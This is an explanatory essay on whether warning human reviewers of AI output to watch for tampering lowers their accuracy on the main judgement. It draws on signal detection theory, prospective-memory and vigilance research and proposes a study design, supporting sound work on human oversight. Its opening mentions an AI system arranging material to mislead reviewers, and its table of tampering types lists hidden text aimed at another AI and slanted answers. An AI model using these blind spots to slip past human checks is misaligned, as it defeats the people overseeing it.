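# Does asking reviewers to watch for tampering change how well they judge the task itself?

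## The question, and how to measure an answer

People who check the work of AI systems usually judge whether each item meets a simple standard, such as whether an answer is right, code runs, or a summary is faithful to its source. Many are also asked to watch for signs that somebody, or the AI system itself, has arranged the material to mislead them. Descriptions of human oversight tend to group the two tasks together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for supervising AI in high-risk settings, lists detecting inaccurate outputs and spotting malicious manipulation as parts of the same activity. Whether a person can look for manipulation without getting worse at catching ordinary errors is an empirical question.

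Suppose a reviewer marks AI answers to physics and chemistry exam problems as right or wrong. After a week, the supervisor adds a warning to the instructions that somebody may have altered some of the answers to mislead the reviewer. The problems, the pay and the choice between right and wrong stay the same. Does the warning change how accurately the reviewer marks the answers?

The *primary task* is the judgement the employer is paying for, here whether an answer is correct. *Tampering* is deliberately altering or slanting the material to mislead the reviewer, and a *watch instruction* is any request, warning or reminder to look for it. A *clean item* is one that nobody has tampered with. A clean item can still be wrong, because AI systems make mistakes in chemistry even without tampering, and a tampered item can be right, for instance when someone has surrounded a correct figure with a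 misleading explanation so that the reviewer rejects it.

The supervisor's sentence could change how often the reviewer marks answers correctly, which is accuracy on the primary task. It could change *calibration*, the match between how confident the reviewer is and how often they are right. Or it could change attention, which includes how long the reviewer spends on each answer, where they look and how tiring the work feels. Any of these can change without the others, and attention is the hardest to interpret. A reviewer who slows from 30 seconds an answer to 45 may be checking the chemistry more carefully, or may be rereading the wording for signs of a trick. Eye tracking can help distinguish the two, which timing alone can't do. Nor is a faster review necessarily a better one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test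 of how well people work with AI assistants, leaves time out of the score because a candidate who submits the AI's output unread is always the fastest.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Of the three, accuracy needs more than a single percentage, because a reviewer can err either by passing a bad answer or by rejecting a good one. The *hit rate* H is the share of bad items that the reviewer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* F is the share of good items that the reviewer flags. For the primary task, "bad" means incorrect. A study of tampering can also calculate both rates for how well the reviewer tells tampered items from clean ones, but it should keep the two sets of figures separate.

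Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in statistics and psychophysics in the early 1950s, turns these rates into two more informative numbers. It assumes that every answer gives the reviewer some evidence that something is wrong. Bad answers give more on average, but the amount varies, so some good answers look suspicious and some bad ones look fine. The reviewer objects whenever the evidence passes a *threshold*, or criterion, which the reviewer chooses, knowingly or not. Wixted (2026) points out in *Signal Detection Theory* that task instructions and incentives can both influence this threshold.

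The calculation uses a function called z, which converts a rate into a distance. Picture a bell curve, with its middle at zero and distances along the bottom marked in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. For any share p, z(p) is the point on that line with a share p of the curve to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, because half of the curve lies to the left of the middle; z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

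d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average bad item and the average good item as the reviewer experiences them. At zero the reviewer cannot tell them apart, and larger values mean clearer separation. The threshold c is zero when the reviewer leans neither way, negative when the reviewer objects on little evidence, and positive when the reviewer is reluctant to object. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses the reading, so it helps to check the formula before comparing studies.

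In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the ratings that a panel of AI agents had given to teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors planted in those ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.1, which means the experts had some ability to tell good ratings from bad, and a c of about +0.7, which means they were reluctant to object. That reluctance accounts for much of the low catch rate.

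### One loss of accuracy, two causes

This example uses the reviewer of exam answers again and assumes that half of the answers are wrong. Before the watch instruction, d′ is 2 and c is 0. The table shows that starting point and two possible results of the instruction.

| | d′ | c | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | Per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84% | 79 bad answers passed, 79 good ones rejected |
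| Attention lost | 1.5 | 0 | 77% | 23% | 77% | 113 bad answers passed, 113 good ones rejected |
| Threshold moved | 2 | −0.79 | 96% | 42% | 77% | 18 bad answers passed, 208 good ones rejected |

If looking for tricks draws attention away from the chemistry, the evidence gets noisier, d′ falls, and both kinds of mistake become more common. If the warning only makes the reviewer suspicious, they can judge the chemistry as clearly as before, but they reject answers on less doubt. They then accept almost no bad answers but reject more than two in five good ones. Accuracy drops by seven points in both cases, so a manager who sees only that figure can't tell which has happened.

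The two problems need different remedies. A reviewer who has lost attention needs more time per answer, or someone else to search for tampering. Neither does much for a reviewer who reads each answer well but has become too quick to object. That reviewer needs to know how common bad answers are, to see some of the good answers that were rejected, and to learn what harm a wrong rejection does. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in threshold. Remedies based on that finding would fail if sensitivity were falling instead. Stanislaw and Todorov also cite research on juries in which instructions about the meaning of reasonable doubt changed jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. A watch instruction is also about how much doubt to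 have, so there is some reason to suspect that it will act at least partly on the threshold.

The tie at 77% depends on the *base rate*, the share of answers that are wrong. If one answer in ten is wrong, the reviewer who lost attention still scores 77%, but the suspicious reviewer drops to 62% because there are more correct answers to wrongly reject. If nine in ten are wrong, the suspicious reviewer scores 93%, well above the starting point of 84%. A study that used such a mix would report that suspicion improves accuracy.

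Nor is a lower threshold always a mistake. Peh and colleagues give the standard rule for the best place to put it:

β* = [P(good) ÷ P(bad)] × [(value of accepting a good item + cost of rejecting one) ÷ (value of catching a bad item + cost of missing one)]

Here P(good) and P(bad) are the shares of good and bad items, and β* is how many times more likely the evidence should be under "bad" than under "good" before the reviewer objects. The matching threshold is c = ln(β*) ÷ d′, where ln is the natural logarithm. With half of the answers wrong and equal stakes on both sides, β* is 1 and the best c is 0. The suspicious reviewer, with a c of −0.79, is behaving as though the stakes were nearly five times as high for a bad answer as for a good one. That weighting is hard to defend for homework help, but it may be about right for answers about drug doses, in which case the extra rejections are justified.

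Both measures rest on assumptions. Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is independent of the threshold only if the evidence from good and bad items follows two bell curves of equal width, and that the equal widths are particularly doubtful. If the assumption fails, a pure change of threshold can look like a change in sensitivity. One reason to collect graded confidence ratings is that they make it possible to test this assumption, which plain right-or-wrong marks do not. Small samples are also a problem, because a reviewer who catches ten bad answers out of ten has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds half an item to the hits and to the false alarms, and one item to each total, so that ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

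### Measuring confidence

To measure calibration, a study asks the reviewer to attach a probability to each verdict. A reviewer is well calibrated at the 90% level if nine in ten of the answers they call "90% likely to be wrong" are wrong. The usual summary score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. In one series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, it rained only about half the time when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more.

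The Brier score, in its common modern form, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability that the answer is wrong and o is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who says 90% scores 0.01 on that item if the answer is wrong and 0.81 if it is not. Saying 50% always scores 0.25. Brier's original version added up the squared differences for every possible outcome, so for a yes-or-no question it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the modern figure.

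The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in every verdict and is right 84% of the time. The Brier score is 0.138. If accuracy falls to 77% and confidence stays the same, the score worsens to 0.194. A reviewer with 77% accuracy and 77% confidence would score 0.177, so only 0.017 of the 0.194 comes from overconfidence. The rest comes from being right less often. A study of whether a watch instruction harms calibration therefore has to report confidence against accuracy directly, as well as the Brier score. Distrust could also lower confidence more than accuracy, making reviewers too unsure of sound verdicts.

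### Accuracy and threshold reported separately

Two experiments from 2026 show how much readers can learn from the separate figures, though neither experiment asked participants to watch for tampering. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave word puzzles to 290 people in the United Kingdom. Each screen held 16 words, some of them red herrings, and participants judged whether a particular theme was present. One group worked alone. Three groups saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The first of these saw only the recommendation, the second also saw an explanation, and the third also had tools for exploring other readings. A fifth group had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

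Neither Brier scores nor sensitivity (d′) differed significantly between the groups, but the decision threshold (c) did. Compared with people working alone, c was lower by 0.19 for those given only a recommendation, by 0.34 for those also given an explanation, and by 0.21 for those also given tools for exploring. The group with tools but no recommendation had a threshold close to that of people working alone. A "hit" in this experiment meant finding a theme that was there, so a lower threshold made people readier to say a theme was present, not readier to reject work. Time per decision changed separately from these measures, averaging 28.9 seconds with only a recommendation and 48.5 seconds with tools but no recommendation. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but knowledge made no difference to the threshold.

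Each person made only 20 decisions, half of them in training, so a modest difference in sensitivity could have gone unnoticed. Still, the arithmetic of the exam reviewer shows how easily a shift of this size can hide. Moving c from 0 to −0.2 at a d′ of 2 raises false alarms from 16% to 21% and costs half a percentage point of accuracy. Few experiments could detect the half point. (Benk and Miller's participants started from a much stricter threshold, so their own figures would run differently.)

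The other experiment comes closer to the exam reviewer's job. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge AI answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong. One group saw the model's step-by-step reasoning, and another saw arguments for and against the answer. Both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, but the reasoning group accepted 76.0% of the correct answers and the two-sided group accepted 67.7%. It follows that the reasoning group rejected 45% of the wrong answers (hits) and 24% of the correct ones (false alarms), while the two-sided group rejected 53% and 32%. That gives a d′ of 0.58 and a c of 0.42 for the reasoning group, and a d′ of 0.54 and a c of 0.19 for the two-sided group. Palod and colleagues conclude that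 only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong. Their pooled figures, from 25 people in each group, fit at least as well with the interpretation that both groups discriminated about equally and the two-sided group was readier to object.

### The design that would answer the question

An experiment on watch instructions has to vary two things independently: whether reviewers receive the instruction, and whether the material contains any tampering.

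| | Every answer clean | Some answers tampered with |
|---|---|---|
| No watch instruction | Ordinary marking, the baseline | Harm that tampering does to unwarned reviewers |
| Watch instruction | Cost of the warning when there is nothing to find | Benefit of the warning, and its cost on the clean answers in the same batch |

Comparing results down the left-hand column isolates any harm the instruction does to reviewers' judgment of the task. The answers are identical and none of them is a trick, so any difference in d′, c, calibration or time comes from the instruction. The right-hand column shows the instruction's benefit, which is that reviewers catch more tampered answers and perhaps give fewer wrong verdicts on them. The clean answers in that column matter too, because finding one real trick may make a reviewer more suspicious of everything that follows, and then the harm would be larger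 than the left-hand column suggests.

Reviewers cannot forget a warning once they have read it, so the study should randomly assign who receives it and give the uninstructed group an equally long reminder about something harmless, such as checking units. Each batch needs both right and wrong clean answers, or the study cannot calculate both H and F for the primary task. The screen should ask separately whether the answer is correct and whether someone has tampered with it. With a single "reject" button, a reviewer who finds the chemistry sound but the wording suspicious cannot record both judgments. Asking for reasons also helps. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested AI models as auditors of restaurant recommendations and checked whether the models, when they rejected a flawed recommendation, named the requirement it violated. They did in 98% of cases, so those correct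 rejections were not just luck from a general habit of rejecting.

Much research on detection leaves out some of the measurements needed to answer this question. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 lay people whether photographs of damaged goods and similar evidence were authentic or AI-generated. Participants were right 64.8% of the time. Because the study included authentic pictures, it can report both how often people missed fakes and how often they mistook authentic pictures for fakes. However, participants had no other task, such as deciding whether the damage justified a refund, so the study cannot show how looking for fakes affects that kind of judgement.

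Studies that contain only bad items have a worse problem. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) scored AI reviewing systems on 100 errors planted in research papers, and it acknowledges that the results do not measure false positives, which are correct passages flagged as errors. A system that objected to every sentence would have caught all 100. Wixted makes the same point with a memory test in which people see 25 faces and are later tested on only those 25. Someone who answers "yes, I saw this one" every time gets a perfect score, even with no memory of the faces.

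Testing reviewers only on tampered answers can reverse the finding about a watch instruction. If every answer the exam reviewer sees is tampered and wrong, the hit rate is the only available measure. It falls from 84% to 77% for the reviewer who lost attention, so the warning appears to do harm, but rises from 84% to 96% for the reviewer whose threshold moved, so the warning appears to work. On a normal mix of answers, both would have lost seven points of accuracy. Peh and colleagues note that scoring only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, so they mix true but surprising statements in with the false ones and penalize candidates who "correct" them. The hit rate can also hide a large change in how reviewers treat correct work. As recommendations came with longer accounts of how carefully someone had checked them, Chen and colleagues' AI auditors kept rejecting over 99% of the flawed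 ones, but the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct ones to rejecting 96%.

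## How a second thing to look for takes attention from the first

Psychologists have studied something close to a watch instruction under the name *prospective memory*, which means remembering to do something later, when the occasion arises. A driver who plans to collect a prescription on the way home has to notice the pharmacy while attending to the traffic. In the laboratory version, a person works steadily at a main task while also intending to respond differently if a certain cue appears. The exam reviewer's position after the supervisor's warning is much like this. Marking answers is the main task, the warning supplies the intention, and a sign of tampering is the cue.

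The laboratory version is the easier of the two because participants know exactly what counts as a cue and nobody has tried to hide it. The main tasks are also mostly simple and quick, which limits how far the results apply to marking chemistry.

### One trial, and how to compute the cost

In *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes*, Valdez and Bugg (2026) had 136 students decide whether strings of letters were real words. Each trial opened with a digit. A 1 meant the student only had to judge the letters, and a 2 meant they should also watch for the name of a fruit. The letters appeared one second later, and the student pressed J for a word or F for a nonword as quickly and accurately as possible, but pressed Enter if the word was a fruit. Students did 120 trials in a row judging only the letters, 120 in a row also watching for fruit, and 240 in which the two kinds alternated.

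*Monitoring cost* is the difference in performance between the two unbroken runs. Valdez and Bugg dropped the trials on which a fruit appeared, so the difference reflects performance on clean items only. For the timing, they also dropped the trials that the student got wrong. The average word judgement took 625 milliseconds without the watch and 678 with it, a slowdown of 53 milliseconds, or about 8%. Students judged 94% of the strings correctly without the watch and 93% with it, a small but statistically significant difference. They caught only about three fruits in five.

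A drop from 94% to 93% correct is a larger loss of sensitivity than it looks. If the errors were spread evenly over words and nonwords, d′ fell from about 3.1 to about 2.95. The same drop in d′ would take the exam reviewer, who starts with a d′ of 2, from 84% of answers marked correctly to 82%. This conversion is rough because the published accuracies are rounded, but it shows why the effect is harder to detect when the main task is easy: the same loss of sensitivity lowers accuracy less.

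When watch and no-watch trials alternated, students took 692 milliseconds on the no-watch trials, almost as long as the 696 they took on the watch trials. That was 67 milliseconds slower than in the unbroken run without the watch, even though the digit told them each time that no fruit could come. Part of this may be the effort of switching between two sets of instructions. Guynn, whose 2003 experiment Valdez and Bugg set out to repeat, proposed another explanation, that watching combines a general readiness to treat anything as a cue, which is hard to turn on and off, with a check of the particular item, which is easy to start and stop.

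Valdez and Bugg's other experiment fits that account better. Students pressed keys to show where an asterisk had appeared while they memorised short lists of words and, on some trials, watched the lists for fruit. The key presses took 694 milliseconds in the run without the fruit task and 744 in the run with it. When the two kinds of trial alternated, presses on the trials without the fruit task took 731 milliseconds. Accuracy stayed at 94% throughout. In both experiments, people who had to watch on only some trials also performed worse on the others. A supervisor who asks for a tampering check on every second answer should therefore expect some slowing on all of them.

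### How large the cost is, and when it appears

People usually do a task more slowly when they must also watch for something else. Anderson, Strube and McDaniel (2019), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Costs in Prospective Memory*, reviewed and pooled experiments that measured a main task with and without this second demand, and they focus on explaining the slowing. Accuracy falls less often. Valdez and Bugg note that most studies using word judgements find only slower responses, while people do less accurately on some other main tasks, such as matching colours.

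*Search efforts and face recognition* reports a larger effect. In it, 351 people did a main task alone, then did it while also watching for particular people. Accuracy on the main task fell from 75% to 72%, and the average response time rose 16%, from 1,203 to 1,394 milliseconds. A minority of very slow responses raised those averages, but the slowing remained after a correction for them. These participants had more room to get worse than students who judged words with 94% accuracy.

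Averages like these include both people who were actively looking for the cue and people whose attention had drifted. *Strategic monitoring improves prospective memory* (Peper and Ball, 2023) pooled 25 experiments that help separate the two. In each, one group knew when the cue could appear, for instance only in the second block, and another believed it could appear at any time. The useful comparison is during the stretches when no cue could appear, because both groups had the same intention but only the second had reason to look for the cue.

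On those stretches, the group that could relax was faster, averaging 863 milliseconds against 971 for the group still looking. The difference was 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.56), so a typical person who was still looking was slower than about two-thirds of those who were not. The group that could relax was also more accurate, but only by 0.09 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.16), a fifth of the difference in speed. The pooled accuracy averages round to 94% for both groups. For simple tasks without a deadline, then, watching for a second thing mainly slows people down and has little effect on their accuracy.

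Knowing when to look also improved detection, by 0.31 standard deviations overall, but the gain depended on how predictable the risky items were. It was 0.46 when they came in blocks and 0.49 when people could see a risky stretch approaching. When risk varied at random from one item to the next, the gain was 0.10, and the interval included zero. People then have to decide for each item whether to look, and Peper and Ball suggest that this extra step offsets the benefit of the information.

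Watching for a second thing can slow people down even when it never appears. *How important is importance for prospective memory?* (Walter and Meier, 2014) describes an experiment by Loft and colleagues in which people judged words while watching for eight particular ones. Some people were never shown any of the eight, but stressing the importance of watching for them slowed these people too. The experiment was short, so it doesn't show whether people would keep looking through a long session in which nothing turns up.

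Most of the studies in Walter and Meier's review told participants that watching for cues mattered more than the main task, or that it mattered less. When watching came first, people usually caught more cues and did worse on the main task. There were a few exceptions, including one study in which young adults did not respond to the emphasis. This can also happen without an explicit ranking. *I Won't Forget to Do It If It's Important* found that people caught more cues when they could earn money for doing so, or when doing so mattered to somebody else, and in both cases the main task suffered more than under standard instructions. A supervisor who repeats the tampering warning in capital letters is probably shifting reviewers' effort from judging the task to looking for tampering, whether or not that was the intention.

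### Cues that the main task brings up, and cues that it does not

Some cues take almost no extra attention to watch for. Ball, Vogel and colleagues (2020) give the example of a person judging whether strings of letters are words. The word "sister" would be a *focal* cue, because the main task already requires the person to read and recognise it. Any word beginning with S would be a *nonfocal* cue, because recognising a word does not draw attention to its first letter and the person has to check that separately. People almost always detect focal cues more often than nonfocal ones, and watching for focal cues typically slows the main task little or not at all, while watching for nonfocal cues does slow it. In *Looking for cues over time*, too, the extra slowing appeared only when the cue was nonfocal.

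Walter and Meier describe an experiment by Einstein and colleagues in which people sorted words into categories while watching for either one specific word or any word containing the syllable "tor". Stressing the importance of the watching task helped people detect the syllable but also interfered more with their sorting. It had neither effect for the specific word, which people already caught nearly every time, leaving little room for improvement.

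*Effects of cue focality on the neural mechanisms of prospective memory* points out that the distinction between focal and nonfocal cues is one of degree. A cue is more focal the more the information that gives it away overlaps with the information the main task uses. The same piece of tampering can therefore be focal for one reviewer and nonfocal for another. The table applies this idea to a reviewer who checks exam answers by reworking the chemistry.

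| Tampering | Does reworking the chemistry expose it? | Kind of cue |
|---|---|---|
| A changed number or sign in a step of the calculation | Yes, the step comes out wrong | Mostly focal |
| A value that differs from the one in the question | Only if the reviewer looks back at the question | In between |
| An invented source for a plausible constant | Only if the reviewer looks the source up | Mostly nonfocal |
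| Reassuring wording around a weak step | No, the reviewer reads the words for their chemistry | Nonfocal |
| Text hidden in the file for another AI system to read | No | Nonfocal |
| A slant that shows only across many answers | No, each answer can look normal by itself | Nonfocal |

For a reviewer whose job is to check references, the invented source would move to the top of the table, and the changed sign might drop to the bottom.

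Even the first row is a less favourable case than the word "sister". A reviewer who reworks the step will notice that the sign is wrong, which is enough for the primary task. To report tampering, the reviewer also has to consider whether somebody changed the sign on purpose, and checking the chemistry does not involve that question. A general warning also leaves unclear what to look for. Valdez and Bugg class fruit names as nonfocal because the students knew the category but not the particular words, and "anything that might mislead you" is a much looser category than fruit. A vague watch instruction therefore falls at the end of the scale where the second task takes the most attention from the first, whatever form the tampering takes. A narrow instruction, such as "check that every value matches the question", should take less, because it specifies a comparison that already helps the reviewer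 judge whether the answer is correct.

### Lost capacity or added caution

Researchers disagree about why nonfocal watching slows people down, and the answer affects what an instruction to watch will do to accuracy. The older explanation is that attention is limited, so looking for cues leaves less for the main task. *Slow down and remember to remember!* (Heathcote, Loft and Remington, 2015) proposes a newer explanation, *delay theory*, in which the main task loses no attention. People delay their answers because they could otherwise give a routine response before recognising the cue.

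Models of decision-making make the difference precise. In these models, evidence builds up until it reaches a set level, called the response threshold, and the person then answers. *Evidence Accumulation Modeling of Event-Based Prospective Memory* (Strickland, Loft and Heathcote, 2019) uses the speed of the build-up as a measure of attentional capacity. The response threshold, less confusingly called *caution*, is different from c, the threshold for objecting. Raising c makes a reviewer slower to reject and quicker to accept, whereas raising caution makes the reviewer slower to do either.

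In the simplest model of this type, evidence drifts toward the correct verdict at an average rate v, with random noise, and the person answers when it has moved a distance a from its starting point in either direction. With the noise set to 1,

accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2va))

average time = (a ÷ v) × (2 × accuracy − 1)

Lost capacity lowers v, and added caution raises a. The next table starts with a reviewer who marks 84% of answers correctly, taking 30 seconds on each, and then changes v, a, or both.

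| | Time per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No watch | 30 seconds | 84% |
| Capacity lost: v falls by 10% | 31 seconds | 82% |
| Caution added: a rises by 10% | 35 seconds | 86% |
| Capacity lost, and enough caution added to make up for it | 37 seconds | 84% |

If reviewers can take as long as they like, the lost-capacity explanation predicts that they will judge the chemistry less accurately, and the extra-caution explanation predicts that they will judge it more accurately. Steady accuracy doesn't rule out lost capacity, because a reviewer can make up for the loss by taking nearly a quarter longer, as the last row shows.

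If the supervisor allows only 30 seconds per answer, reviewers cannot take extra time to be careful. If the warning has reduced a reviewer's capacity, she cannot make up for it and will mark fewer answers correctly than an unwarned colleague under the same limit. If delay theory is right, evidence about the chemistry builds as fast as ever and the two reviewers judge it equally well. The search for tampering suffers instead, because the warned reviewer has to give a verdict before she has noticed the signs.

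The main support for delay theory comes from fitting such models to data. Two earlier analyses had concluded that watching slows the build-up of evidence. Heathcote and colleagues refitted those data, along with two new sets, and found that the rate of build-up hardly changed while caution consistently rose. In another team's results, they found that people slowed down selectively on the kinds of item that might contain a cue. An earlier experiment by Loft and Remington, described by Ball and colleagues, also supported delay theory. Participants could not answer until a tone sounded. A forced wait of 600 milliseconds was enough for them to spot any animal name as well as they spotted one specific word. For the harder syllable "tor", it took a wait of 1,600 milliseconds.

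Ball and colleagues then tried to repeat the result and mostly could not. In their first three experiments the forced wait made no difference, and in the fourth the gap between focal and nonfocal cues persisted at delays of up to 2,500 milliseconds. A fifth experiment with 249 people found that waiting narrowed the gap. But if waiting is what helps, people with poor control of their attention should gain the most from it, and they gained no more than others. Other evidence also counts against delay as a full explanation. Anderson (2020), in *Understanding Task Interference in Prospective Memory Using On-Line Probes*, interrupted participants to ask how difficult the work felt and how motivated they were. The slowing was associated with difficulty, as the capacity account predicts, and not with motivation.

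The accuracy figures also suggest that looking for a second thing takes attention from the first. If people were only being more cautious, their accuracy on the main task should rise, but it fell slightly in Valdez and Bugg's word judgements and Peper and Ball's pooled results, and by three points in the study of watching for people. These drops are small, and a mixture of lost capacity and added caution would fit them all.

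Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of main task. Judging whether "table" is a word may leave enough spare attention for a second job. Ball and colleagues note that signs of shared capacity appear when the main task is demanding. In *Prospective Memory in the Red Zone*, for example, participants tracked ships crossing a display, and watching for a second thing drew on the same capacity as the tracking. *Cognitive control and capacity for prospective memory in complex dynamic environments* (2019) used simulated air traffic control and found that watching for a second thing made people more cautious, but less so under heavy time pressure. People also found extra capacity as the demands rose, but past a certain limit the two jobs competed.

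Marking chemistry, reading code and checking a summary against its source are closer to air traffic control than to judging single words. A reviewer with time to spare can probably offset much of the effect of an instruction to watch for tampering by working more slowly. A reviewer who is near the limit of what they can handle, or has a quota to meet, is more likely to become less accurate on the primary task without noticing, because the review will not take visibly longer.

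### Searching for two things at once

Eyesight is also a limit, because a person can look closely at only one place at a time. Koslov, Bulls and Lewis-Peacock (2022), in *Distinct monitoring strategies underlie costs and performance in prospective memory*, tracked the eye movements of 30 students as they searched for two things. Each screen lasted two seconds and showed a ring of ten arrows, with photographs of a face on one side and a scene on the other. The main task was to say whether any arrow pointed directly right. On some trials the students also had to watch for a particular photograph they had been shown beforehand, which might not reappear. The photographs were too far from the arrows for the students to inspect both at once.

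Watching for the photographs slowed the arrow search by about 76 milliseconds and hardly lowered its accuracy. Eye-movement recordings showed that when the slowdown was large, students had looked at the photographs early and often, and when it was small, they had dealt with the arrows first and looked at the photographs later and less often. Slowdown and eye movements together predicted whether people would catch the photograph better than slowdown alone. A reviewer who slows by only a second or two after a warning may be checking efficiently, or may be leaving the check until the end and often skipping it. Researchers have also recorded the eye movements of people reading code.

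Finding metal weapons and finding explosive devices are both central to an airport screener's job. Menneer and colleagues found that people searching X-ray images of luggage were less accurate when they looked for both at once than when they looked for one kind at a time, which is an argument for dividing the search between people. Weapons and explosives look different on the screen, so no single mental picture fits both. Much the same is true for a reviewer looking for both an honest mistake in a calculation and a sentence written to stop the reviewer from checking it.

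## What happens when tampering is rare and the session is long

At 30 seconds an answer, the exam reviewer marks about 120 answers an hour. If one answer in a thousand has been tampered with, the reviewer sees a tampered answer about once every eight hours. Psychologists have studied both long periods of watching and rare targets for decades, but mostly in people who had no other task at the same time. Their results therefore apply mainly to how well the reviewer keeps spotting tampering, and less to how well the reviewer keeps judging the chemistry.

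### Why detection falls during a long watch

In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a clock-like dial in regular steps and report the rare double steps. Some kept watch for two hours. After the first half hour they missed many more of the double steps, and they did not recover later in the session. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the research that followed in *The vigilance decrement*. They report that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Reminding reviewers to stay alert for tampering is mostly urging of this kind, so it probably would not prevent the decline.

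Theories of the decline fall into two broad groups. Depletion theories hold that watching uses up a limited supply of mental resources, which only rest restores. Resource-sharing theories hold that the supply stays the same but people gradually shift more of it to other things, such as daydreams, because the task is so unrewarding.

Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, tested whether performance declines because people run out of attention or because of how they manage it. For nine minutes, 595 students watched characters appear about once a second and pressed a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. The task paused for ten seconds after every 90 characters. During the pause, about half of the students saw their accuracy score, and the others saw only that the block had ended. d′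 fell by 0.17 per block without the score, or about 0.7 from the first block to the fifth, but by only 0.03 per block with it. Both groups rested for equally long, and seeing a score cannot restore a depleted supply of attention, so Robison and colleagues attribute the decline to how people manage their attention.

Other recent work also favours resource-sharing. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) introduce studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind-wandering and the decline in performance over time. They still conclude that no single theory explains the whole decline. For a manager, this means rest breaks alone may not be enough, because a reviewer who never learns whether the search for tampering is achieving anything has little reason to keep it up.

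### Sensitivity, threshold or a wandering mind

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about why people detect fewer rare signals as a session goes on. That year, Broadbent and Gregory traced the decline to a stricter threshold for reporting a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell signals from other items. Parasuraman later concluded that sensitivity falls only when items arrive at least about every 2.5 seconds and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on an answer works much more slowly than that. But See and colleagues, who pooled 138 experimental conditions in 1995, found losses of sensitivity across a much wider range of tasks.

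Some of those losses may be measurement artifacts. Suppose a reviewer's d′ for tampering stays at 3 while the threshold c rises from 0.5 to 1. Hits fall from 84% to 69%, and false alarms should fall from 2.3% to 0.6%. But in a short test, a few careless key presses can keep the recorded false-alarm rate at 2.3%. The formula then gives a d′ of 2.5, so the reviewer appears to have lost sensitivity despite distinguishing tampered answers from clean ones as well as before.

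Thomson and colleagues, whose work Klein and Feltmate discuss, tested this possibility by asking people to watch a series of words for four-legged animals. One group's series also included other animals as lures, which drew more false alarms than household objects did. When they compared responses to the targets and the lures, the threshold had risen but sensitivity had not fallen. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur, but they think Thomson and colleagues overlooked much of the older evidence and shouldn't rule out losses of sensitivity altogether.

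A more informative method varies how obvious the signal is and plots how often people report it at each strength. The steepness of the curve shows sensitivity, and its horizontal position shows the threshold. *Lapses*, moments when the mind is elsewhere, make people miss even the most obvious signals, which lowers the top of the curve. McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, where 356 people judged the distance between two small marks through visual noise, 40 times a minute. The researchers chose these conditions to encourage a loss of sensitivity. The threshold rose and lapses became more frequent, but the data gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion with a different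 task.

*Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, used a task closer to a reviewer's work because it required judgement rather than eyesight. Participants played a cybersecurity officer. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four numbers and decided whether together they indicated normal or malicious network activity. One display in five was malicious. Over 12 minutes, neither hits nor false alarms changed clearly among the 180 people analysed. Lapses rose from about 5% of displays to 7%, but people also became slightly better at estimating the average of the numbers, which partly hid the effect of the lapses. The researchers excluded 20 people who performed very poorly in any third of the session, some of whom may have been those whose attention faded most.

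A reviewer who merely starts to need more evidence before reporting tampering can go on marking as before, but one whose attention lapses gets worse at both marking and watching for tampering. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people watched a clock for double steps while pressing buttons in response to flashes of light. As time went on, they missed more double steps and responded to the lights more slowly. Breaks of 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. But pressing a button is much simpler than marking an answer, so the experiment does not show whether watching for a long time makes people judge another task less accurately.

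### Why people miss what they rarely see

Even a fresh reviewer is likely to miss tampering if it is rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues found this pattern in people searching pictures for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Later experiments found the same *low-prevalence effect* in searches of baggage scans and mammograms and in drivers looking for road hazards. Some of the misses come from answering too quickly. In one follow-up, people given the chance to correct their last response caught their own mistakes.

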